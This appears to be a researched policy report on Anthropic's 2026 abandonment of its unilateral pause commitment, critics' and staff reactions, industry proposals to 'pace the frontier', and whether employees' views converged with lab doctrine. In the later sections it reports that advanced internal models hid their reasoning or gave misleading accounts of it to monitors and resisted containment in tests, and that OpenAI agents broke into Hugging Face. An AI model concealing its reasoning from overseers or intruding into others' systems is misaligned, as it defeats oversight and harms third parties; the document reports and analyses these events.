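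He also argued that a lone pause would probably fail as a warning. In the political climate of 2026, he thought, it would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He thought a company in the lead would be more credible proposing that everyone slow down. He could imagine circumstances in which a unilateral pause would be right, and had described some in a private document, but he did not trust anyone to define them well enough in advance to make a promise.

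Hubinger said people should now put less weight on responsible scaling policies, because the policies had depended on regulation that had become extremely unlikely. The new version of Anthropic's policy relied on transparency instead. His colleague Sam Bowman agreed that staff had misjudged the political environment of 2026, and called this sad.

Kaplan and Hubinger both blamed the end of the promise on conditions outside the company, so by their reasoning Anthropic might reasonably renew it if rivals slowed down or governments passed strong laws. Karnofsky's argument would still apply, because he objects to fixing the conditions for a pause years before anyone understands the situation. He and Kaplan could support the same policy and still disagree about whether the old one was sensible to try.

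Early evidence supports Karnofsky's view that achievable goals get work done. By April, Anthropic had launched the security research projects on its Roadmap and finished an internal report on how it stores data. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that by 6 October, almost three months early, the company had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards. Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence that this work would succeed. But none of these examples shows what happens when meeting a goal would mean delaying an important model, which is the case the old promise was meant to cover.

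### What the critics said employees had promised

Habryka made the most detailed accusation. He reported that Anthropic employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus, who was tied up so that he could not follow the Sirens. When he asked about the disputed assurance that Anthropic would not push the frontier, he said, they almost always replied that the RSP, by contrast, was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

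Some also told Habryka that Anthropic aimed to resist hacking by states, and was ready to pause if it couldn't. He had thought that aim unachievable and said so repeatedly. By his account, they told him he lacked the expertise to judge and should defer to Anthropic's head of security. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements to him had been clear and consistent.

Critics also argued that a promise the company can revise at will is not a real promise. One commenter said the condition that mattered was whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea, because if they didn't, they would change the policy. A forum user called aysja said people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then structure, which many saw as the whole point of the policy. aysja also believed that some people had made career decisions because of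 that structure.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, said that Anthropic and its staff had used the firmer interpretation to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. He thought it plausible that it had also helped the company raise money, but could not confirm this.

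Habryka wrote that the employees who had reassured him had gained social acceptance for working at Anthropic and were now worth at least tens of millions of dollars each. Another commenter was astonished that people were writing long replies to Karnofsky without mentioning his financial interest. Dario Amodei was likely to become a billionaire when Anthropic went public, and so was Karnofsky, through his marriage to Daniela Amodei.

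Others complained about what Anthropic had failed to say. I.M.J. McInnis argued that Karnofsky was treating political will as something that happens to a company, when Dario Amodei had spent years telling the public that a pause was not worth considering. McInnis wrote that if competition really was forcing Anthropic to abandon things that were good for human survival, the company should be "screaming from the rooftops". Williams and Freund argued more calmly that, by Anthropic's own logic, only strong regulation could solve the problem, yet the company's efforts to get it seemed to lag behind.

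Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had once said it would. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted people to hold the company responsible for having published it. Chris Painter of METR liked the plans for more transparency, but he told TIME that without a threshold that could halt development, danger might rise gradually with no single moment that sets off alarms.

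### How staff replied

Karnofsky accepted that the claims about broken promises were probably partly true, but said he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what, or who had made important plans based on those promises. He couldn't recall hearing such promises first-hand. He said that large projects he had worked on before had changed almost beyond recognition, and that he would never have agreed to a policy that could change only in its details.

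Karnofsky also denied that Anthropic could revise the RSP whenever it liked. He had begun pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025, and it had taken a year of hard work. He wanted future revisions to be somewhat easier. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* reports that Amodei and the board approved version 3.0 unanimously. The process was slow, but that doesn't answer the critics, because the same leaders who would have had to order a pause could also remove the obligation to do so.

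Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded much more. He thought version 3.0 was a better policy, though he felt something like grief for the first version's spirit. He wrote that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had presented a "much more ironclad view" of the commitments than the company now took. He said this reflected poor judgement, including his own. He also agreed that the RSP had played some role in recruiting, although he thought the talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more.

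His admission largely settles whether staff gave people the impression Habryka described, because he supported the new policy and had nothing obvious to gain by conceding the point. It doesn't prove that every conversation went as Habryka remembers, or that employees knowingly misled anyone. Habryka doubted that the employees had been deceived themselves, since by his account they were senior people who had drafted the policy.

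The staff's financial interest is a good reason to examine their arguments closely, but it can't show that the arguments are wrong. Karnofsky had proposed escape clauses before he took a job at Anthropic, which counts against the idea that he invented the argument to protect the company's value, though he was already married to its president. The same financial interests help explain why outsiders wanted a binding promise, because a company's later judgement becomes a poorer substitute for an earlier commitment as the company stands to earn more from its next model.

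In October 2026 Amodei offered the company's behaviour as evidence, pointing out that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*). The following month he still called pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition is much harder to meet than the old one, which concerned whether particular safeguards were ready.

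On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at serious cost. Pausing releases is a smaller step than pausing development, and in early December nobody could know how long the pause would last. Still, no rule forced Anthropic to pause, which gives some support to Karnofsky's claim that dropping the commitment did not mean going ahead regardless of risk.

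### Which earlier statements fit the later account?

Karnofsky's earlier statements fit the change best. He had presented if-then commitments mainly as a route to regulation, and had explained how a company might get out of them. The fit is imperfect because METR's 2023 introduction to the idea, which he still cites, said a company using its escape clause should tell its employees, board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks that language was too strong. Under version 3.0, if Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model, it has to explain its reasoning in a Risk Report and say what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. A long technical report would probably cause less alarm than a company announcing that it has broken its own safety limit.

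Hubinger's theory is consistent, but it doesn't match his tone in the earlier exchange. He says he claimed only that the policy made the conditions for a pause clear, not that Anthropic would never change them. Thomas agreed that critics had taken the quotation out of context, and it was an accurate answer to the question Hubinger was asked. But Hubinger wrote that Anthropic "commits to pausing", and he expected that the commitments might really force it to. A reader wouldn't have guessed from this that the company might remove the condition before meeting it.

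Joseph was right that the policy could make safety work urgent, as the ASL-3 classifiers showed. But his argument depended on Anthropic being unable to release a model until that work succeeded, and version 3.0 removed that restriction for the harder safeguards. What the employees told Habryka about hacking by states matches later events least well. They said Anthropic would achieve the necessary security or pause, but Karnofsky later wrote that it could not do so in time and should not pause.

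Kaplan's denial of a U-turn is also hard to defend, because the new policy contradicts it. Version 3.0 states that the previous RSP "committed to implementing mitigations" that would bring risks down to acceptable levels, regardless of what other developers did. This slightly overstates the old promise, since it leaves out the escape clause. But critics could reasonably read the old policy as a commitment, given that Anthropic itself describes it as one.

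Staff could have corrected them sooner. Thomas said that by January 2025 employees had wide access to early discussion of something like version 3.0. Anthropic issued versions 2.1 and 2.2 that spring with the promise still in place. Outsiders did not learn that the company was reconsidering the promise until it published the replacement, more than a year after those discussions began.

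## What did staff say when their leaders called for slower progress in 2026?

Five months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief executive joined more than a thousand AI company employees in asking the US government to help make a slowdown possible. By December, leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had proposed ways to slow the whole industry. Many staff agreed, and some wanted to go much further.

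### The staff statement of July

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signers saw a real risk that capabilities would then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over more of its own development.

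The signers asked for the means to slow AI development, not for a slowdown. They wrote that the world "may need the option to buy time", but they set no limit or date and did not commit their own companies to anything. People who wanted to halt AI development immediately could sign alongside people who hoped the tools would never be used, which helps explain why 1,171 had signed by July 29.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Dario Amodei signed it with four other Anthropic co-founders: Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Anca Dragan of Google and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division. John Schulman, who had told Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that labs might need to pause together, signed as chief scientist of Thinking Machines, another AI company.

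Seventy-six people added comments in a personal capacity, and their views differed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said that people must coordinate to slow it down, which goes further than the statement's request. Schulman wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Laura Weidinger of Google worried more that a mindless race would leave no room for governance or the public interest. Matthew Rahtz, also of Google, had spent three years testing what models can do and was still shocked by the recent pace.

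Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, made the comment most relevant to the company's deployment doctrine. He expected new models every couple of weeks, each significantly raising the consequences of misuse and misalignment, and worried that work on these risks would fall behind. OpenAI had long argued that frequent releases keep each step small, but Carroll expected steps that were both frequent and large. If so, releasing often would give nobody time to adjust.

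### A resignation, and Amodei's first essay

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, says he left over unsafe development practices and a tendency to underestimate what AI can do. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) says he feared that AI could cause human extinction.

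Other researchers had left AI labs with similar warnings. But Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time key staff who were still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. A year earlier, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI had thought he might be risking his career by criticising a subpoena.

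Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, going further than the July signers, who had asked only for the option to slow down. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mostly because models were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, more capable but no better aligned, might take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

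His plan had three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law makes this difficult.
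3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, bearing in mind how hard it is to verify that anyone is complying.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, using evaluators, which does not slow anything down by itself. Amodei put this step first because he thought no company could trust another's promise to go slower without it. He also wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. He did not say how slow would be slow enough, but he thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

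Evan Hubinger, who had defended Anthropic's old promise as a pause "done right", quoted the essay on X and wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". In February he had said that the regulation he once counted on was extremely unlikely. Sam Altman and Elon Musk also welcomed Amodei's proposal. By November the labs had agreed to set shared safety standards under a White House accord on superintelligence.

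### Pachocki's limit, and Kaplan's reply

The July signers had asked for tools, and on 22 November Pachocki offered one. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he proposed that labs compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts each next piece of text. A lower score means better prediction. Pachocki considers perplexity a good guide to general intelligence because he thinks most AI methods merely harness what a model gains by learning to predict a very large body of text.

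Pachocki published OpenAI's scores, on a logarithmic scale, even though they would give competitors a clearer view of its progress. The scores fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the newest models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He expected further transformative abilities to appear at about 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know what they would be and warned that labs might not be testing for them.

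He therefore wanted developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each one until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone would be a successor to today's practice of monitoring the reasoning that models write out as they work. But Stanciuc points out that he did not say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect. Without a number, nobody can tell whether the limit would prevent OpenAI from training a model it already plans to train.

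Altman called the article the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, and researchers at METR, the independent evaluator, welcomed the data. It is unclear whether perplexity would work as a limit. The forum post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do. This lowers their score per piece, so comparing the scores directly would make Anthropic look much closer to any fixed limit than it really was.

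The measure also leaves out everything a lab does to a model after pretraining, the first stage of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although they came out almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 was far more capable. If labs had agreed in 2023 to go no more than slightly below GPT-4's score, the agreement would have blocked the large GPT-4.5 and hardly anything else OpenAI built before late 2025. However, scores have been falling quickly since GPT-5.3, so a limit might have more effect now.

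Pachocki acknowledged these difficulties himself. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four that he named, including how hard it is to compare labs and how little can be learned from the score about particular dangers. They thought a limit would still be useful alongside other measures. Perplexity is a number, which makes it harder to manipulate than a lab's written argument that its model is safe.

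Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's curve, which Mowshowitz had urged the company to release four days earlier. But he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on pretraining loss, which is equivalent to perplexity.

Kaplan used figures that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) to illustrate how loss and ability can diverge after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thought a lab could, at almost no cost, change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model.

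He also objected that a limit on pretraining would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. He thought this might be the riskier way to improve a model. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this practice, and it had evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, the limit could slow AI progress but make AI less safe.

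Kaplan proposed also tracking a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers both companies describe, but they are harder for a rival or a regulator to check, and a score one company calculates internally is not yet a common standard. Anthropic had its own reason to dislike a measure that might make its models look nearer the limit, but OpenAI's figures still support Kaplan's main point.

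### Amodei's second essay

On 30 November, between those two articles, Amodei said what he wanted the law to require. Amodei organised *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* around five principles. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes most of the details:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
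2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.
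5. The government would pace the frontier, by stopping companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

He also wanted the government to be able to block public releases and internal use, through a process with clear rules. Under his proposal, states could go further than the federal law in most areas, and complying with the federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits. The proposal went much further than the disclosure law he had argued for in June 2025.

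The fifth principle closely resembles the if-then commitment that Anthropic abandoned in February, but it would also bind OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's staff can fairly say that this is consistent, because Kaplan had objected to Anthropic making the commitment alone, and Hubinger had always expected governments to turn such commitments into regulation. Until Congress acts, though, no lab has to keep the commitment.

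In the meantime, Anthropic took smaller steps, which Lotz (2026) described in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. It would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

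Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, estimated that the six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought his model slightly underestimated the delay. He estimated that a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout the coming acceleration. On generous assumptions, a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months.

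These figures are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, but they need not contradict Amodei. He was measuring how far the postponement set Anthropic back against its rivals, while Lifland was estimating how much it would delay danger. Research continues while a training run is postponed, so Anthropic can make a real commercial sacrifice and still delay danger very little. This is a good argument for Amodei's own view that one company cannot control the pace of frontier AI development alone.

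Amodei still ruled out a pause as infeasible and undesirable because he did not want authoritarian states to build AI first, valued AI's benefits, and believed people could build it safely.

### Had the doctrines changed?

Amodei explained why he had not called for this earlier. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compared studying alignment on them to trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He described current models as an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong.

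His argument in 2026 was consistent with his earlier views. In 2023 he and Anthropic were already saying that much safety research needed stronger models, and he had told Patel that he hoped labs or governments would slow down if the danger became serious enough.

But the argument considers only how alignment researchers would use the extra time. In the same essay, Amodei writes that a slower pace would let the public deliberate about how society uses AI. The public could have done that in 2023 too, without a better model. Governments could also have used a delay to prepare for the biological attacks that he warned senators about that July. His explanation shows that a slowdown would have helped alignment researchers less in 2023 than in 2026, but not that a slowdown made little sense in 2023.

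In November Amodei also wrote that Anthropic's theory of change "remains the same today", and that everything was simply happening faster. This is defensible, because he had never defined the race to the top as going as fast as possible, and he had asked for regulation since 2023. Letting evaluators in before anyone requires it is also the kind of example that, under the doctrine, rivals are meant to copy.

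Amodei offers Anthropic's record over six years as evidence that leading the field does more good than harm. Mowshowitz gives the best reason to doubt this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), arguing that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so encourages its rivals to do both. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. That was a side effect when he thought AI was advancing at a tolerable speed, but speed is now the danger he most wants to reduce. By his own account, the harm was smaller for most of the years he cites.

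Anthropic is still trying to lead and still says that leading is how it influences others, so calling this a reversal would go too far. But Amodei has given up hope that competition between labs could produce enough caution without a law that forces them all to slow down. A market leader may well be the most credible company to ask for such a law, as Holden Karnofsky argued in February, but it also has the most to gain if the rules preserve everyone's position.

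OpenAI's doctrine changed more, with less explanation. In 2023 Altman suggested that labs might agree to slow the growth of computing power. OpenAI left that idea out of its 2025 article, but Pachocki's limit revives it in another form. In the article, the company relied on progress being continuous, so that lessons from one model would be useful for the next. Pachocki expects that as perplexity falls smoothly, models will gain abilities nobody can name in advance and current ways of auditing them will get worse. If he is right, experience with one model is a much poorer guide to the next.

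He also wanted labs to test the safety case for such a model before anyone used it, because lessons from public use would come too late. Labs could still use iterative deployment below each limit, but the decision to cross one would depend on what researchers understood beforehand.

### Who moved first?

The staff statement came about six weeks before Amodei's first essay and nearly four months before Pachocki's article. Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki had all signed it, so the timing doesn't show that employees pushed reluctant leaders into action. A junior employee takes little risk by signing what the chief executive has signed. In the same month as the statement, Demis Hassabis, then still running Google DeepMind, had also proposed a body that could coordinate a slowdown.

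Amodei took his title from the July statement, and his embedded evaluators are the kind of voluntary mechanism that Schulman requested. So the statement probably made it easier for leaders to go further in public. The comments are better evidence of independent pressure than the signatures are, because Gao called for an actual slowdown in July and Amodei did so only in September.

The effect of Coxon's resignation is harder to judge. Amodei was probably already working on his three-step plan, which deals with antitrust law and China, before 8 September. The resignation and the colleagues who supported it may have affected the plan's timing more than its content. Amodei attributed his change of mind to faster progress and the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI had already tied its pace of development to new safeguards in August, soon after the break-in. Events seem to have influenced staff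 and leaders at about the same time.

### Models that staff doubted anyone could release

By late November, some employees' concerns went well beyond those of their leaders. On the 24th, Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), based on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. The most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them.

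Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several employees said executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were, and some feared the executives would put profit first.

All this comes from anonymous sources, and it is unclear how many people "many" refers to. But neither company disputed the account in the replies that Mills printed. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Six days later, Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models.

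If labs keep their best models to themselves, iterative deployment can no longer give society time to adjust to those models, and each lab comes close to being the lab in a basement that Altman warned students about in 2024. Axios' sources said labs could sell products made with a hidden model, for example in science or mathematics. That would bring in money and spread some of the benefits, but people would see the results without seeing what the model can do.

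The race to the top would also weaken, because recruits, customers and rivals can respond only to practices they can see. Anthropic's embedded evaluators would help, since they could report on how carefully the company handles a model that no customer has used.

Anthropic's reply also points to a deeper problem for all the doctrines, which mostly treated release as the moment when a model becomes dangerous to other people. Unreleased models were behind the Hugging Face break-in, and a model can speed up research without any outside users, so a company could still be racing even if it never released another model. The proposals of autumn 2026 therefore concern training and internal use, which a doctrine about release hardly covers.

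### Should the labs set the pace?

Some critics thought the labs should not be the ones to decide how fast to go. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei sincerely believed what he wrote, but thought he put his commercial ambitions ahead of his conscience, since he was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf argued that all the September proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. That suspicion was reasonable after what had happened to the promise to pause.

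Karpf was particularly sceptical about embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them with the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He wrote that an evaluator who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there, and one who earns as much will depend on the same funders. He thought the arrangement would resemble Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more than banking supervision.

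METR's record so far is better than this suggests. In its October review, METR openly doubted Anthropic's methods for detecting risk, which a captured auditor would not have done. But METR can only publish its opinion, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. In his second essay, Amodei answers part of the objection by calling for a law that would require every frontier company to admit evaluators and would also allow the government to block a model. He published the essay after Karpf's article, and Anthropic still benefits if Congress adopts practices the company already follows.

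Lifland objected that Amodei was asking for too little. He wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. He thought American companies should resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. He expected that it would take many years to make the risk very small, far longer than America's lead, so a domestic slowdown could not be enough. Amodei writes as if a year or two might do a great deal. Neither can know how long alignment will take, but a plan that fails if alignment takes ten years is a weak basis for calling the risks "very small".

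Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would build AI first remains the hardest objection to a pause. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had partly answered it by arguing that slowing American labs would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, since Chinese companies also do their own research.

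The bluntest criticism came on 18 November, as Anthropic was going public. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited its decision to drop its promise to pause. By 24 November, over 1,000 people had signed, from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The accusation would apply to OpenAI at least as well, but Anthropic had invited it by claiming for years that its presence in the race made other labs safer.

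## Did individual positions move toward the official ones, and why?

Most individuals did not move toward their lab's official position, at least among the people whose statements are easiest to follow. Several of the best-known defenders had helped write their lab's doctrine, so they agreed with it from the start. Others moved away from it, usually after changing jobs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, moved most clearly toward a doctrine, but he warmed to gradual release only after leaving the company.

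Convergence means that a person's stated position moves toward the official framing over time, or the official framing moves toward theirs. Showing it requires dated statements from before and after the shift. The table lists some for eight people, arranged by when they were made relative to the job in the first column. A blank cell means the person has no known public statement on the doctrine from that period, or has not left the job.

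| Person and job | Before the job | While defending the doctrine | After a revision | After leaving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jack Clark, OpenAI | | Feb 2019: hopes a concrete case will improve debate about AI's harms | Aug 2019: says the field will need past examples of handling risky research | 2024: says the GPT-2 warnings claimed too much on too little evidence |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI | Feb 2018: urges researchers to weigh risks before publishing | Feb 2019: presents withholding GPT-2 as an attempt to start a norm | | Mar 2025: defends the gradual release and rejects OpenAI's new account of it |
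| Jan Leike, OpenAI | | Aug 2023: calls AI labs among the best places for alignment research | | May 2024: says safety has taken "a backseat to shiny products" |
| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | | Mar 2023: calls open-sourcing powerful AI unwise | | Jun 2024: plans to release nothing before superintelligence. Nov 2025: values gradual release more |
| Holden Karnofsky, Anthropic | 2024: supports if-then commitments with an escape clause | Late 2025: would judge a pause by what it could achieve | Feb 2026: says promising to pause alone was never a good idea | |
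| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | | Oct 2023: calls scaling policies pauses "done right" | Feb 2026: puts less weight on such policies. Sep 2026: says development is becoming too fast to keep safe | |
| Joe Carlsmith, Anthropic | Nov 2025: thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, but that no lab has an adequate plan | | | |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Feb 2019: helps write OpenAI's announcement about GPT-2 | 2025: says that in a race to the top "it doesn't matter who wins" | Nov 2026: says it works better if Anthropic leads, and asks for a law to slow every lab | |

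Only Brundage has entries from both before and after he joined OpenAI, and his view changed very little. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report he wrote as first author while at Oxford, recommended that researchers in some areas assess the risks of their work before publishing it. His co-authors included Clark and Amodei, who already worked at OpenAI, so three of the people behind the GPT-2 decision had argued for this kind of caution a year earlier. When Brundage and OpenAI disagreed about GPT-2 in 2025, OpenAI's account of the episode had changed more than his.

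Anthropic's official position moved toward Karnofsky's. In a podcast interview in late 2025, the host asked him at what level of capability Anthropic would stop. Karnofsky said he was speaking only for himself and would not try to be consistent with the RSP. He would not want to continue if a model could do unlimited harm and showed clear signs of wanting to. In less certain cases, he would ask what a pause could achieve. About four months later, Anthropic replaced the RSP with the version he had been pushing for, which contained no general commitment to pause.

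Hubinger's view did move along with company policy, but the reason he gave, the poor prospects for regulation, had nothing to do with Anthropic.

### Leike changed labs more than he changed his mind

Jan Leike worked at DeepMind for four years before joining OpenAI in early 2021, according to the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). By July 2023 he and Sutskever were leading OpenAI's new superalignment team, which had four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people.

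That August, Leike told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that AI labs were among the best places to do this work. He himself raised the objection that a lab that wants to release its models has competing incentives. He answered that his team had been able to try many things on GPT-4 before it came out, so they knew its weaknesses and what worked. He added that labs had plenty of money and a reason to spend it on alignment. He said he was "really happy" that OpenAI was willing to speak openly about the risks.

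A listener asked why OpenAI did not perfect GPT-4's safeguards before risking a catastrophe with stronger models. Leike replied that this would not help much with the harder problem of aligning superintelligence, and that he wanted as much progress as possible to be ready by the time GPT-5 arrived. He evidently expected OpenAI to keep building, but he was not arguing for early release. He also warned Wiblin against assuming models would stay well aligned as they improved, because researchers would face different problems once models understood their own situation and could think of good ways to deceive people. OpenAI's 2025 case for iterative deployment depends on lessons from one model carrying over to the next, and Leike was already cautious about that in 2023.

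He had been more openly critical that March. Days after GPT-4 came out, he asked on Twitter whether it was wise to rush language models into every part of the economy when nobody understood how they worked. This criticism does not appear in his interviews.

Leike resigned in May 2024. He explained that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also accused the company of breaking a promise to give his team 20% of its computing power (Hetzner, 2024, *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*). OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike soon joined Anthropic, where he later co-led an alignment team.

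Leike had defended doing alignment research inside a frontier lab, and he acted on that belief again by moving to another one. But he had lost confidence in OpenAI, and it is hard to say when. He wrote that safety had been losing out to products "over the past years", a period that probably includes the August 2023 interview. He may have kept some criticism to himself that summer, or he may have come to see those years differently once his team ran short of computing power. His parting message suggests that he still thought OpenAI could improve, because he told colleagues they could change its culture and that he was counting on them.

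### Sutskever, and how the result depends on the claim

Sutskever announced his departure a few days before Leike explained his own, and was much more polite. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". A month later he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. GZERO Media quotes him telling Bloomberg that SSI's first product would be a safe superintelligence and that the company would "not do anything else up until then". The founders said this would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure.

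In November 2025 Patel asked Sutskever whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence. "Maybe," Sutskever said. He still saw merit in avoiding what he called the rat race, which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said superintelligence might take a long time, and he also saw great value in letting people see powerful AI out in the world. He later told Patel that he had changed his mind over the past year in a way that might affect the company's plans: "I now place more importance on AI being deployed incrementally and in advance."

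Sutskever reasoned that people, including most who work on AI, can't imagine it being much stronger than what they use every day, and that reading an essay about powerful AI does not compare with watching it work. He predicted that once AI began to feel powerful, companies would become much more paranoid about safety, fierce competitors would work together on it, and governments and the public would want to act. Altman had also written that early release would help people and institutions understand AI, but he mostly wanted them to adapt to it, whereas Sutskever hoped they would become alarmed enough to be careful.

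Whether this counts as convergence depends on which claim one takes to be OpenAI's official position. Its doctrine includes at least three:

- **Claim A:** A lab should release weaker models before it builds superintelligence.
- **Claim B:** Powerful AI should reach the public gradually.
- **Claim C:** A lab makes its models safer by learning from public use.

The next table marks Sutskever's statements as for, qualified or against each claim. A dash means that he took no position.

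| Statement | Claim A | Claim B | Claim C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jun 2024: SSI will release nothing before a safe superintelligence | Against | – | Against, by implication |
| Nov 2025: "Maybe" SSI will keep to that plan | Qualified | – | – |
| Nov 2025: Any plan would include gradual release, with the AI learning on the job | – | For | Qualified |
| Nov 2025: Deploying AI incrementally and in advance matters more than he used to think | For | For | – |

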